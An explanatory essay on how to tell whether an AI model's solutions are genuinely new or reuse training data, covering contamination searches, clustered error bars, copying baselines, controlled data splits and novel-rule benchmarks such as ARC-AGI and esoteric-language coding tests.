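The strongest judgment that a result contains a new idea concerns the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that for some problems with many constraints, even finding a poor approximate solution is extremely hard. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October, along with 371 other results. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, read the proof that night. In text messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

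In this setting, a code is a way of writing down a proposed solution with so much redundancy that a quick random check will expose most errors. Moshkovitz compared the new code with two established ones, the long code and the short code, and said it was neither. Because Moshkovitz knew these most similar codes well, and much of the proof depends on the new one, the comparison is better evidence about structural novelty than a search for matching text could be.

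Still, it was a first impression, and Moshkovitz found the paper nearly unreadable without AI help, with confusing citations and no explanation of how some earlier work could apply despite known impossibility results. It is hard to tell which parts of a proof are new before anyone understands it. Moshkovitz also suspected there might be a proof using a more natural code, the half-space code. If so, the conjecture was closer to existing work than OpenAI's proof was.

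A more general argument is that the Unique Games Conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis were far from earlier work, because many specialists knew the relevant papers and wanted to settle these questions but couldn't. This is reasonable, but people may also fail because they look in the wrong place or because the useful papers belong to another field.

Both seem to have happened with the unit distance problem. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can't grow much faster than n. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine describes it as innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. According to OpenAI, these came from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary integers. But Erdős's own construction can be understood through one such extension,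 the Gaussian integers. The solution was therefore far from earlier work on the problem in field but considerably closer in technique.

The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture. She says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the experts who later studied the AI's answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Nobody can test that claim now, and it is easier to make once the answer is known. But it is a useful warning against judging a problem's novelty by how many years it has been open.

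The unit distance result is evidence against one simple kind of reuse, in which a model merely repeats the field's prevailing opinion. Such a model would have tried to prove the conjecture. The same goes for the unitary synthesis problem, a question about quantum computers from the October release. Aaronson, who posed it with Greg Kuperberg in 2007, says the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

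The released proofs also don't give a success rate. If OpenAI's model had tried 400 problems to produce its 372 results, it would have solved 93% of them, but if it had tried 40,000, less than 1%. In the second case, the solved problems might be the ones closest to known methods. One real solution shows that a model can solve some open problems, but not how likely it is to solve the next one. To estimate that, an evaluator needs to fix a list of targets in advance, and might prefer invented rules to famous conjectures because it is easier to control what is new about the rules.

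### Problems with no known best answer

A problem can also be unsolved when people have good answers but nobody knows the best one. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 156 such problems from computer science, and a later version has 240. The model writes a program, and an automatic evaluator scores the quality of its output. In one problem, the program has to pack a set of block shapes into the smallest possible grid. A human expert's program filled 87% of the grid and GPT-5's filled 47%. Changing the number of shapes produces as many new instances as needed, so memorizing particular packings wouldn't help much.

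The methods may be very familiar, though. Of the original 156 problems, 107 are adapted from programming contests on sites such as Codeforces, and Olmo 3's training data contains many problems similar to those on such sites. A model can start with a standard method for a related problem and get a reasonable score without any new idea. Mang and colleagues found that models often settled for algorithms that worked but were clearly not the best available. One would expect this if models were reusing standard methods, but the study didn't test that explanation. The later version also reports that small changes in a problem's wording can affect how well models do.

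The large gap between people and models partly results from how the team chose its contest-based problems. Reviewers checked that the human reference solution was significantly stronger than the best model's, so a problem that models already solved well would not have qualified. GPT-5 is also long out of date.

A score well above the human reference would be the most informative result on such a test. A packing density of 47% might come from a textbook method, and even 87% might come from a published program that the evaluators had overlooked. If a model reached 95%, and a careful search found no earlier program that came close, it would at least have improved on the known solutions. An evaluator would still have to read the program to tell whether the improvement came from a new idea or from tuning an old one.

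## How to measure a target's distance from the training data

A specialist can judge the novelty of one program or proof by reading it, but an evaluator with dozens of targets needs a procedure that other people can repeat. Suppose the evaluator has 40 private programming tasks from the shipping company and wants to know how well a model's success on them predicts its success on tasks with new structures. The evaluator has to identify the features each solution depends on, look for them in the training data, and test how well copying alone would do. The evaluator then needs to compare the model's score on the tasks with their distance from the training data and, where possible, should also change what the model has learned from and test it again.

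### Name the features before seeing the score

For each task, the evaluator writes down what a solver has to know or work out. For the date parser, this is mostly the public standard, and for the duplicate invoices, it is how the port and billing modules interact. It helps to have a programmer solve the task and note what took the most time, because a task description often leaves out the hard part. All this should happen before anyone sees the model's results, because an evaluator who knows that the model failed a task can easily find some way in which the task was unusual.

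The choice of features can greatly change the outcome. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) ranked six kinds of model on 18 divisions of data into training and test sets, most of them designed to test whether a model can recombine familiar parts. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.22, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of rankings exceeded 0.7. Random variation in training explains some of the disagreement, since τ between a ranking and its rerun was only 0.76. But even when divisions used the same definition of recombination, their rankings hardly agreed if the underlying data differed.

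The models were small and are now old, and a ranking of only six models is coarse. Still, the result is a good reason to choose two or more definitions of distance in advance and report results for all of them. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) found a similar problem in materials science, where evaluations based on rules of thumb led to substantially biased conclusions.

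### Search the data and measure what the search misses

The usual tool for a large search is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The amount of computation is manageable, since Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data in two days on eight graphics processors.

Embeddings tend to reflect a text's topic as well as its method, so a high similarity score doesn't prove that two problems have the same solution. In the Olmo 3 search, almost none of the low-scoring candidates were semantic duplicates, but even above a similarity of 0.8, only 60% to 85% were. The opposite error is harder to notice, because two problems about different subjects can have the same solution but score low, and then nobody looks at the pair. An evaluator could miss fewer of these pairs by searching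 with a short description of the method ("keep a running total and start over when it falls below zero") as well as with the task's own wording.

A person or a language model then has to judge the candidates. The language model that Spiesberger and colleagues used recognized at least 96% of the pairs that people had labeled as posing the same task. But when the test problem was a special case or a component of the training problem, the model missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. The CodeForces figure is seven of 23 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 51%.

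The miss rate matters most for targets with few relatives. If the judge misses 30.4% of relatives, and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses all $k$ relatives of a target is $0.304^k$. That is 30% for a target with one relative and less than 3% for a target with three. Many of the targets the search labels as new may therefore have one or two relatives that the judge missed.

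False alarms can also outnumber correct matches, because most candidates are not relatives. The judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the unrelated pairs. Suppose a search returns 1,000 candidates, 50 of them real relatives. At these rates, the judge would accept about 35 of the 50 and about 52 of the other 950, so most of its hits would be wrong. The team therefore had a stronger model check the hits.

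Neither error rate covers relatives that the search missed, because the judge never saw them. The evaluator can estimate what share the search misses by planting known relatives in the data, such as reworked versions of the 40 tasks, and counting how many it returns. Searching only a sample of the data misses far more. If a target has 100 relatives spread randomly through a corpus, a 1% sample contains none of them about 37% of the time.

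### Group the targets into families

Two tasks belong to the same family if solving one provides most of what is needed to solve the other. Grouping tasks into families lets the evaluator report each target's family support and count the independent pieces of evidence in the test.

Suppose the 40 tasks form eight families of five, and the model solves half of all the tasks. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.6, then once the model has solved one task, its chance of solving another from that family is 80%, not 50%. The five results in a family therefore provide much less information than five results on unrelated tasks. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, attributes to Kish:

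$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(m - 1).$$

Here $m$ is the number of tasks per family and $\rho$ is the correlation within a family. For the shipping company's tasks, the design effect is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4, so the 40 tasks give about as much information as 40 / 3.4 ≈ 12 independent ones. If the tasks were unrelated, the standard error of a 50% score would be $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 40}$, or 7.9 percentage points. The correlation within families multiplies this by $\sqrt{3.4}$, raising it to 14.6 points.

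With the same correlation, other designs would give these results:

| Design | Tasks | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 unrelated tasks | 40 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 7.9 |
| 20 families of two | 40 | 1.6 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| 8 families of five | 40 | 3.4 | 11.8 | 14.6 |
| 8 families of ten | 80 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 14.1 |

Doubling the number of tasks in the same eight families adds the equivalent of less than one independent task. However many tasks the evaluator adds, the effective total can't exceed 8 / 0.6, or about 13. Spreading the original 40 tasks over 20 families would help much more. Letting the model attempt each task several times doesn't solve the problem either, since it only averages out the randomness in the model's answers.

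The effect can be just as large in real tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that estimates the correct standard error from the scores by adding a term for every pair of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so its 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, but only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions.

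This correction is unreliable with only eight families. According to *GYROval*, such estimates tend to be too small when there are few groups, and the usual minimum is about 50 groups. Alternatively, the software library *evalci* (2026) repeatedly draws whole groups at random and recalculates the score, but here it would have only eight groups to draw from.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the standard methods on simulated data with known answers. Even with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. With small sets of grouped questions, intervals corrected for grouping also contained it too rarely. Bowyer and colleagues favor a Bayesian model in which each family has its own success rate and the rates vary around an overall average. For eight families, such a model will give an appropriately wide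 interval.

The larger error applies only if the evaluator wants to generalize to other families. If the company cares only about these eight families, and the 40 tasks are a fair sample of them, the standard error is at most 7.9 points.

### See how far copying gets

A copying baseline is a simple method that can reuse known cases but can't do much else. For a programming task, a nearest-neighbor baseline takes the most similar public program, changes the names and file formats to fit, and runs the hidden tests on it. For a numerical prediction, it copies the value of the closest known case. A family average baseline uses the mean of all known cases in the family, or their most common answer. The baseline must choose its known cases without seeing the correct answer, or its score will overstate how well copying works.

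If a model barely beats such a baseline, its score is poor evidence of anything beyond copying, though the model may still have abilities that the test doesn't measure. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues give an example from ATOM3D LBA, a standard test of whether a model can predict how strongly molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins. A baseline that used only the molecule's weight reached a correlation of 0.436 with the measured strengths, which matched or beat much of the published leaderboard. They found no earlier result on this test that included such a comparison. One recent method, IPBind, reached 0.732, so it had clearly learned much more.

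The evaluator can also withhold the information that should decide the answer. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) did this with six models that combine a language model with biological data. One of them, BioReason, predicts a disease from a DNA sequence and a text about the gene and its role in the cell. When the team shuffled the DNA, 7% of BioReason's answers changed, but its accuracy stayed at 0.847. ChatNT receives only DNA and a question, and its accuracy fell from 0.988 to 0.502 on a task with two equally common answers, about what guessing would achieve.

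BioReason's score might have stayed steady because the DNA contained nothing useful for the task, because the text provided the same information, or because BioReason ignored useful DNA. To narrow this down, Fang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple predictor, on the same numerical summary of the DNA that BioReason's language model receives. The probe could predict the disease, so the summary did contain useful information. They also combined the DNA from one case with the text from another, and BioReason's answer matched the text in 97.9% of these conflicts. This test usefully supplements shuffling because shuffled DNA looks nothing like real DNA, and that difference could itself affect a model's output.

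For the invoice task, the evaluator could hide the billing module from the model. If the model still produced a working fix, the fix probably didn't depend on how the two modules interact, and the task would be less new than it looked. The fix might also pass only because the hidden tests are too weak, so someone should read it.

A rising score doesn't show that a model has started to use the decisive information. Additional training made BioReason more accurate, but the DNA contributed no more to its performance than before.

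### Plot the score against distance

The evaluator can now plot the model's success rate at each distance, with the number of families and a margin of error for each point. A single average would mostly reflect how many familiar tasks the test included.

When researchers can retrain a model, they can control the distance directly. *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called SPECTRA. The user first chooses a property that should affect how well a model generalizes. When the task is to predict whether a tuberculosis sample resists a drug, for example, two samples count as related if they share at least one mutation in the relevant genes. SPECTRA then links every related pair to form a network.

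Next, the program goes through the samples in random order. It keeps a sample and deletes each of that sample's neighbors with a probability called the spectral parameter. Suppose sample A is related to B and C, and D is related to E. If the parameter is 1 and the program reaches A and D first, it deletes B, C and E, leaving two unrelated samples. At 0.5, each neighbor has an even chance of being kept, so some related pairs remain, and at 0 the program deletes nothing.

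SPECTRA puts about 80% of the remaining samples in a training set and 20% in a test set. Ektefaie and colleagues raised the parameter from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and made three random divisions at each step, for a total of 63. They trained the model from the same starting point on each division. The area under the curve of test score against the parameter summarizes the results in one number.

In predicting resistance to the drug rifampicin, a simple statistical model (logistic regression) scored above 0.9 when training and test samples overlapped most. With no overlap, its score fell to 0.5, which is no better than chance. Two neural networks, one based on the protein language model ESM2, scored above 0.7 even then, so they had learned something that carried over to unfamiliar mutations.

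The area under the simple model's curve was still 0.86. Anyone who saw only that number would have missed the fall to chance, so an evaluator should publish the curve itself. The difference had practical consequences, because commercial tests for rifampicin resistance relied on a few common mutations and misclassified many patients in regions where other mutations are common.

SPECTRA also shows that some conventional splits leave considerable overlap between training and test data. In one well-known protein test, which splits the proteins by family, 97% of the test proteins still had a relative in the training set. In a version that splits them by superfamily, a broader group, the figure was 71%, and the accuracy of two neural networks was 50% lower. Splitting protein–ligand complexes by date left an overlap of 76%.

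If scores vary widely at the same distance, the distance measure may be missing something. One neural network's scores on rifampicin resistance varied widely at low overlap. Most of the mutations that matter lie in one short stretch of a gene, and the network did worse when the training and test mutations fell in different parts of that stretch. Measuring only whether two samples shared a mutation was therefore too crude. An evaluator who sees such scatter among the shipping company's tasks should check whether the list of features is missing one.

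Part of the decline in a curve may come from having fewer training examples, since deleting related samples shrinks the training set. SPECTRA also controls only the data for the task at hand, not the data a model was trained on earlier. The area under ESM2's curve ranged from 0.26 to 0.91 across five tasks, and it was much higher on tasks whose proteins resembled those in ESM2's original training data. Five tasks are too few to separate this effect from differences in task difficulty. The curves also take a long time to compute for large models, with one curve for a retrained ESM2 taking five days.

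### When distant targets are also harder

Scores might fall with distance from the training data only because unfamiliar tasks are harder. In Olmo 3's training data, for example, easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates. A model would do better on those problems even if the duplicates did not help.

The evaluator therefore needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on exposure. MIRAGE used the docking program smina, whose success rate was about 23 points lower for families with a single known structure than for well-known ones. SigmaDock, a trained model given the same protein structures, fell 28 points, from 80% to 52%, so difficulty could explain most of its decline. DiffDock-L, another trained model, fell 36 points, from 54% to 18%, which is harder to explain this way.

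Programming has no equivalent of smina. The time experienced programmers need could serve as a substitute, but they also work faster on familiar designs, so using that time to match tasks for difficulty could hide part of the effect the evaluator is trying to measure. Code size and the number of modules involved are cruder measures, but they are less likely to depend on what programmers have seen before.

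### Change the exposure and watch the score

All these comparisons are between separate targets, which can differ in ways nobody thought to measure. With an open model, the evaluator can avoid this problem by training one copy on relatives of the 40 tasks and another on the same amount of ordinary material. The number of relatives should be realistic, as in the soft contamination study's experiment with 500 reworked mysteries among 10,000 examples.

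An evaluator can train a copy of the model on documents about the same topic but with different solutions, which helps separate the effect of the method from that of the subject matter. The evaluator should also score the original model, because extra training can lower performance. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the documents closest to ZebraLogic's puzzles that were not duplicates, its score fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. Another copy, trained on paraphrased puzzles, scored 36.2% on the held-out half. Comparing only the two copies would suggest that the paraphrases added 13 points, but the copy trained on them scored no higher than the original model.

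Because both copies attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task, as Miller recommends for any two models. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 and are equally variable, this halves the variance of the difference. The margin of error still has to allow for tasks from the same family being related.

Removing relatives is a more direct test of what the original training contributed, but it requires retraining the model from scratch, which is rarely affordable for a large language model. Any relatives the search missed would also stay in the data.

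For a closed model, the evaluator can at least add a solved example of a related task to the prompt. If the score rises sharply, the example supplied something the model couldn't reliably produce on its own. If the score doesn't change, the model may already know what the example shows, or the example may not be useful for the task.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Even when an evaluator only wants to know which of two models is better, unequal practice can distort the comparison, because the weaker model may have trained on more tasks of the kind being tested. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same practice first. They fine-tuned 61 models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, separately on the training items of 24 benchmarks, then tested the resulting 1,464 models on the usual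 test items.

The benchmarks' rankings of the models then agreed much more closely. The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and τ increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. One of the largest changes was for NQ-Open, a question-answering test whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

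Suppose model A has trained heavily on a certain kind of puzzle and scores 70%, while model B has trained on almost none and scores 60%. After both train on the same 5,000 puzzles, A scores 72% and B scores 78%. The second comparison is fairer because the original ranking mostly reflected A's head start. The method reduces the difference in exposure but doesn't remove it entirely, so A may keep some of that head start.

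Training every model on thousands of similar examples just before the test makes the test items less new. A high score afterwards shows that a model can learn this kind of task from examples, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. A company that plans to fine-tune a model should care about that, but the score is not evidence about a task for which no examples exist.

The method is also hard to apply to private targets. Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and the shipping company has 40 tasks in total. Some commercial developers don't readily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the gain in agreement might be smaller on a less selective set.

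### Closed and uncatalogued training data

Most of this procedure works best with open training data. For a closed model, the evaluator has to search a substitute, such as Olmo 3's data. Novelty is the distance to the nearest training item, so adding items can't increase it. If the closed model's data include everything in the substitute, a close relative in the substitute therefore proves that the target isn't new to the model. Finding no relative proves little, since the model's data may still contain one. In practice, the two collections overlap only partly, so even a close relative in the substitute shows only that the model probably saw something similar.

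Synthetic text widens the gap. Spiesberger and colleagues note that developers now deliberately reword training material on a large scale, while Olmo 3's main pretraining data contain relatively little of it. Their search also didn't cover the newest synthetic data, which come from reinforcement learning environments. They therefore expect semantic duplicates to be more common in closed training data than in Olmo 3's.

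Checking what was public before the cutoff won't reveal material that a developer generated and never published. A developer might ask a model for 100,000 scheduling exercises, and one of them might contain the shipping company's supposedly unique rule because both have to fit the same constraints on ships and docks. Even the developer won't know unless it searches the exercises.

The developer could run the search for the evaluator, but it would learn what the private targets look like and could train on similar ones. An outside auditor with access to both the targets and the training data could avoid this problem. Without an auditor, the evaluator should state exactly which search found nothing, for example: "We found no relative in a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining text, using a search that misses about 30% of partial matches." This claim is much weaker than calling the target new, but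 other people can check it.

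## How to obtain targets that are new in structure

An evaluator who keeps finding that the available targets resemble existing designs can build a new target instead. Designs are alike in large part because they share constraints, so the new target needs a constraint that earlier designers didn't face. The new constraint also has to affect something a solution depends on. If the shipping company only reversed the order of year, month and day in its timestamps, a solver could quickly adapt a public date parser.

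### Changing one rule

The invented calendar in which each month's length depends on the previous month's cargo is a better alteration. An ordinary parser rejects 30 February by looking up February in a fixed table. No such table exists under the cargo rule, so the program needs the previous month's cargo total to tell whether a date is valid. That total depends on when the previous month ended, which depends on the cargo of the month before that, so the program has to work forward from a known starting date. Working forward through a series is a standard technique, so even this target isn't entirely new, but a copied date parser would fail the tests.

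In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested language models on ordinary tasks and on versions with altered rules, such as addition in base 10 and in base 9. GPT-4, a strong model at the time, did much better on the ordinary versions. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the model had understood each new rule, which helps to distinguish misreading a rule from failing to apply it. The small models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 had similar trouble with invented arithmetic rules.

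### Unfamiliar programming languages

Another approach keeps the problem and changes the programming language. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which people invented mainly as jokes or experiments. Brainfuck has eight commands that work on a row of memory cells, and Whitespace ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks.

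The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any esoteric language, and every problem solved in those languages was among the easiest 20. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to coding agents that could edit files and run programs as often as they liked. (In the first study, models got at most five rounds of feedback.) They dropped the fifth language, Unlambda, because its interpreter was too slow. The scores, in percent, were:

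| Language | Public GitHub repositories | GPT-5.4, best of five prompting methods | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Sonnet 4.6 as an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 | 15.0 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 | 80.0 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 | 70.0 |

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly, so that Python variables could track what each memory cell held. When asked to add two integers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500 bytes of output passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues forbade generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

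A generator of this kind is a small compiler, and compilers are very familiar programs. The agents had therefore found a familiar way to solve a target that looked unfamiliar. Their success is good evidence that they can work in a strange language, but weaker evidence of how they would do on targets that can't be solved in a familiar way.

Sharma and Chopra argued that the low scores in the first study came mainly from a lack of training data, since models solve much harder problems, such as Olympiad mathematics, in familiar forms. This shows that the problems weren't too hard, as the Python scores already had, but Brainfuck might still be hard to write even if it were common. Brainfuck had by far the most public repositories of the esoteric languages, yet it was the worst or joint worst language for five of the six agents. Its very low-level commands seem to matter more than its rarity.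 Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that proving their explanation would require training models on different amounts of a synthetic language of matched complexity.

### Holding out combinations

An evaluator can also show a model every part of a task but hold back certain combinations for the test. Lake and Baroni did this in 2018 with SCAN, a set of simple commands such as "walk twice" that a small neural network had to turn into sequences of actions. With a random split, the network got more than 99% of the test commands right. When it trained on "jump" only by itself, but on other verbs in many combinations, it got about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right.

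Lake and Baroni trained their networks from scratch, so they knew exactly which combinations the networks had seen. Nobody can know this for a language model trained on trillions of tokens. A more practical test is to make the combination longer or deeper than usual examples. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2026 test that did this by asking models whether a function was convex. The models' F1 score fell from about 1.0 for two nested operations to about 0.2 for 100. But a longer chain also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If it got each step right 99% of the time, it would complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, however familiar the combination.

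The evaluator should therefore test the parts separately. Suppose a model writes correct page caching 90% of the time and correct permission checks 90% of the time. If the two tasks didn't affect each other, it would get both right about 81% of the time. If it gets both right only 40% of the time when one program needs both, its failure rates on the separate tasks don't explain the 41-point gap.

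### Hidden puzzles in a familiar format

In the ARC-AGI benchmark, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, each target is a puzzle with its own invented rule. A solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The official scores for ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, come from two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each.

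Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently learned from ARC data and become familiar with the format. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report giving it puzzles as arrays of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colors. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colors those numbers have in ARC.

That doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles or their rules. Chollet and colleagues suspect instead that a model that has practiced on enough public puzzles does well on a hidden set because the two sets are so similar. A developer could strengthen this effect by having a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Chollet and colleagues can't tell how much this familiarity helps or whether developers produced it deliberately.

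A system can solve some ARC puzzles without training on any others. CompressARC, a tiny network that trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best contest system has since reached 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, up from 24.03% the year before. To estimate how much the familiar format contributed to these scores, an evaluator could present the same hidden rules in another form, such as irregular networks instead of grids.

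### Newly invented games

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. Players see a grid, choose from a few actions, and have to discover both the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers compared each game with the others and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

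This is a practical way to measure how much of a new solution an old one already explains, but the threshold is lenient. Suppose two games each take a 200-line program to solve, and the programs share 160 lines. A joint program needs those 160 lines plus 40 for each game, or 240 in total. That is only 40% shorter than the 400 lines of two separate programs, so the games pass, although they share 80% of their code.

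The designers also made the 110 hidden games deliberately unlike the 25 public ones, with little overlap in mechanics. To show that a score on the public games means little, the foundation released software that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

In March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on the hidden games, while at least two people had finished every game. The scores measure efficiency as well as success. The score on each level is a strong human player's number of actions divided by the model's, squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%.

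By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first under the official setup.

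So a low score on new games doesn't prove that a model can't handle new rules, because some of the early failures came from forgetting. The later successes are good evidence that models can work out rules they have never seen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that provides similar evidence. The system kept files of confirmed and rejected guesses about each game and reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training on the test games.

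It is less certain how far this applies to other new structures. Every game uses simple ideas such as movement, containment and gravity, and a developer could have trained a model on many similar games. The foundation warns against this, but outsiders can't check whether such training contributed to Astra's score.

### When generated variety is only in the details

An evaluator who needs hundreds of new targets might have a language model write them. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested how much variety repeated rewriting produces. They gave a model a short program for steering a robot around a grid and asked it to change the program, then to change the new version, and so on for 300 steps.

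For each program, they recorded a *skeleton*, which keeps the control flow (conditions, loops and sequences) but replaces the details with general labels. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard on the left, turn right, otherwise do nothing" both have the skeleton "if a test is true in some direction, do an action, otherwise do an action".

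The table below gives the average counts for four prompts, each run 30 times with a small Gemini model. The last row shows results for a conventional method that replaces random parts of a program with random code.

| Instruction or method | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apply a small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |
| Make minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Restructure slightly | 44 | 16 |
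| Include exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Random replacement | about 270 | about 143 |

The first prompt produced 52 distinct programs, but most of its runs never left the original skeleton, so counting programs would overstate the number of structurally new targets. The prompt is an extreme case, however. Gurkan and colleagues chose it because it had produced the fewest skeletons of 50 prompts, and it asks for small changes, which discourages large ones. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons.

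The study used one tiny language, and asking for a fresh task each time might work better than rewriting the last one. But similar-sounding prompts produced very different amounts of variety, so an evaluator can't judge variety from the prompt. It is safer to count skeletons, or families of targets, before deciding how many new targets the model has produced.

### A convergence check

Even with an invented rule, everyone may still arrive at a familiar design. The check proposed below is inferred from the experiments with independent programmers and the searches for similar training items, and is not an established method.

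The evaluator hires, say, six programmers to solve the target separately. They should have different backgrounds and shouldn't use AI assistants, since programs from the same model tend to be especially similar. The evaluator should specify what the program must do but not how, because a prescribed algorithm would itself make the designs alike. Before the work starts, the evaluator lists the design decisions that make the target hard, and later compares the programs only on those.

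For the cargo calendar, the main decision might be how to find the length of a month. Suppose four programmers recalculate every month from the starting date, one stores a growing table, and one works backwards from the latest shipment. If $n_i$ of the $n$ programmers choose option $i$, the share of pairs that agree is

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{n(n-1)} = \frac{4 \times 3}{6 \times 5} = 40\%.$$

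Six people give only a rough estimate. When four of the six choose the same design, the share of similar programmers who would choose it could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. A unanimous choice is more informative, because it would be unlikely if fewer than about 60% of such programmers favored that design.

The evaluator then searches for the closest known relative of each of the six designs and tests how much of the solution that relative supplies. This can reveal a relative that a search based on the task description missed. For example, the cargo calendar might look unique until someone notices that the popular solution is the same as a standard way of calculating interest month by month.

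If the designs agree strongly and have close relatives, the evaluator should treat the target as familiar. If they agree but the search finds no relatives, the agreement is still a sign that the target may be familiar. The search may have missed some relatives, or the programmers may all have applied a method they learned at school, which the model has probably learned too. But the target could also be new, because the new rule might force a single solution that nobody needed before.

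Disagreement between two designs is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems. Even when only about a third of pairs match, a new design will usually match at least one of 20 earlier ones. The check can therefore show that a target is familiar, but not that it is new.

It helps to run the check on the ordinary calendar too. If almost all pairs agree there and only 40% agree on the cargo calendar, the new rule has probably forced programmers to abandon the usual design. But the extra people cost money, and each could leak the target.

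### Telling novelty from difficulty

Suppose a model scores 95% on tasks with the ordinary calendar and 45% on otherwise identical tasks with the cargo calendar. The 50-point drop then comes from the new rule, but it could be because the rule is unfamiliar, complicated or both.

A third version can help separate the effect of complicated rules from that of unfamiliarity. The Hebrew calendar is also complicated, since the lengths of two of its months vary from year to year under fairly intricate rules, but public code for it is easy to find. If the model scores 85% on the Hebrew version, complicated rules seem to account for about 10 points of the drop, leaving 40 for unfamiliarity. This works only if the Hebrew and cargo calendars are about equally hard to program. The evaluator could check this by timing how long programmers who have never worked with either calendar take to program each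 one. The same method works for arithmetic, where base 8 and base 9 are about equally hard, but base 8 is much more common in computing.

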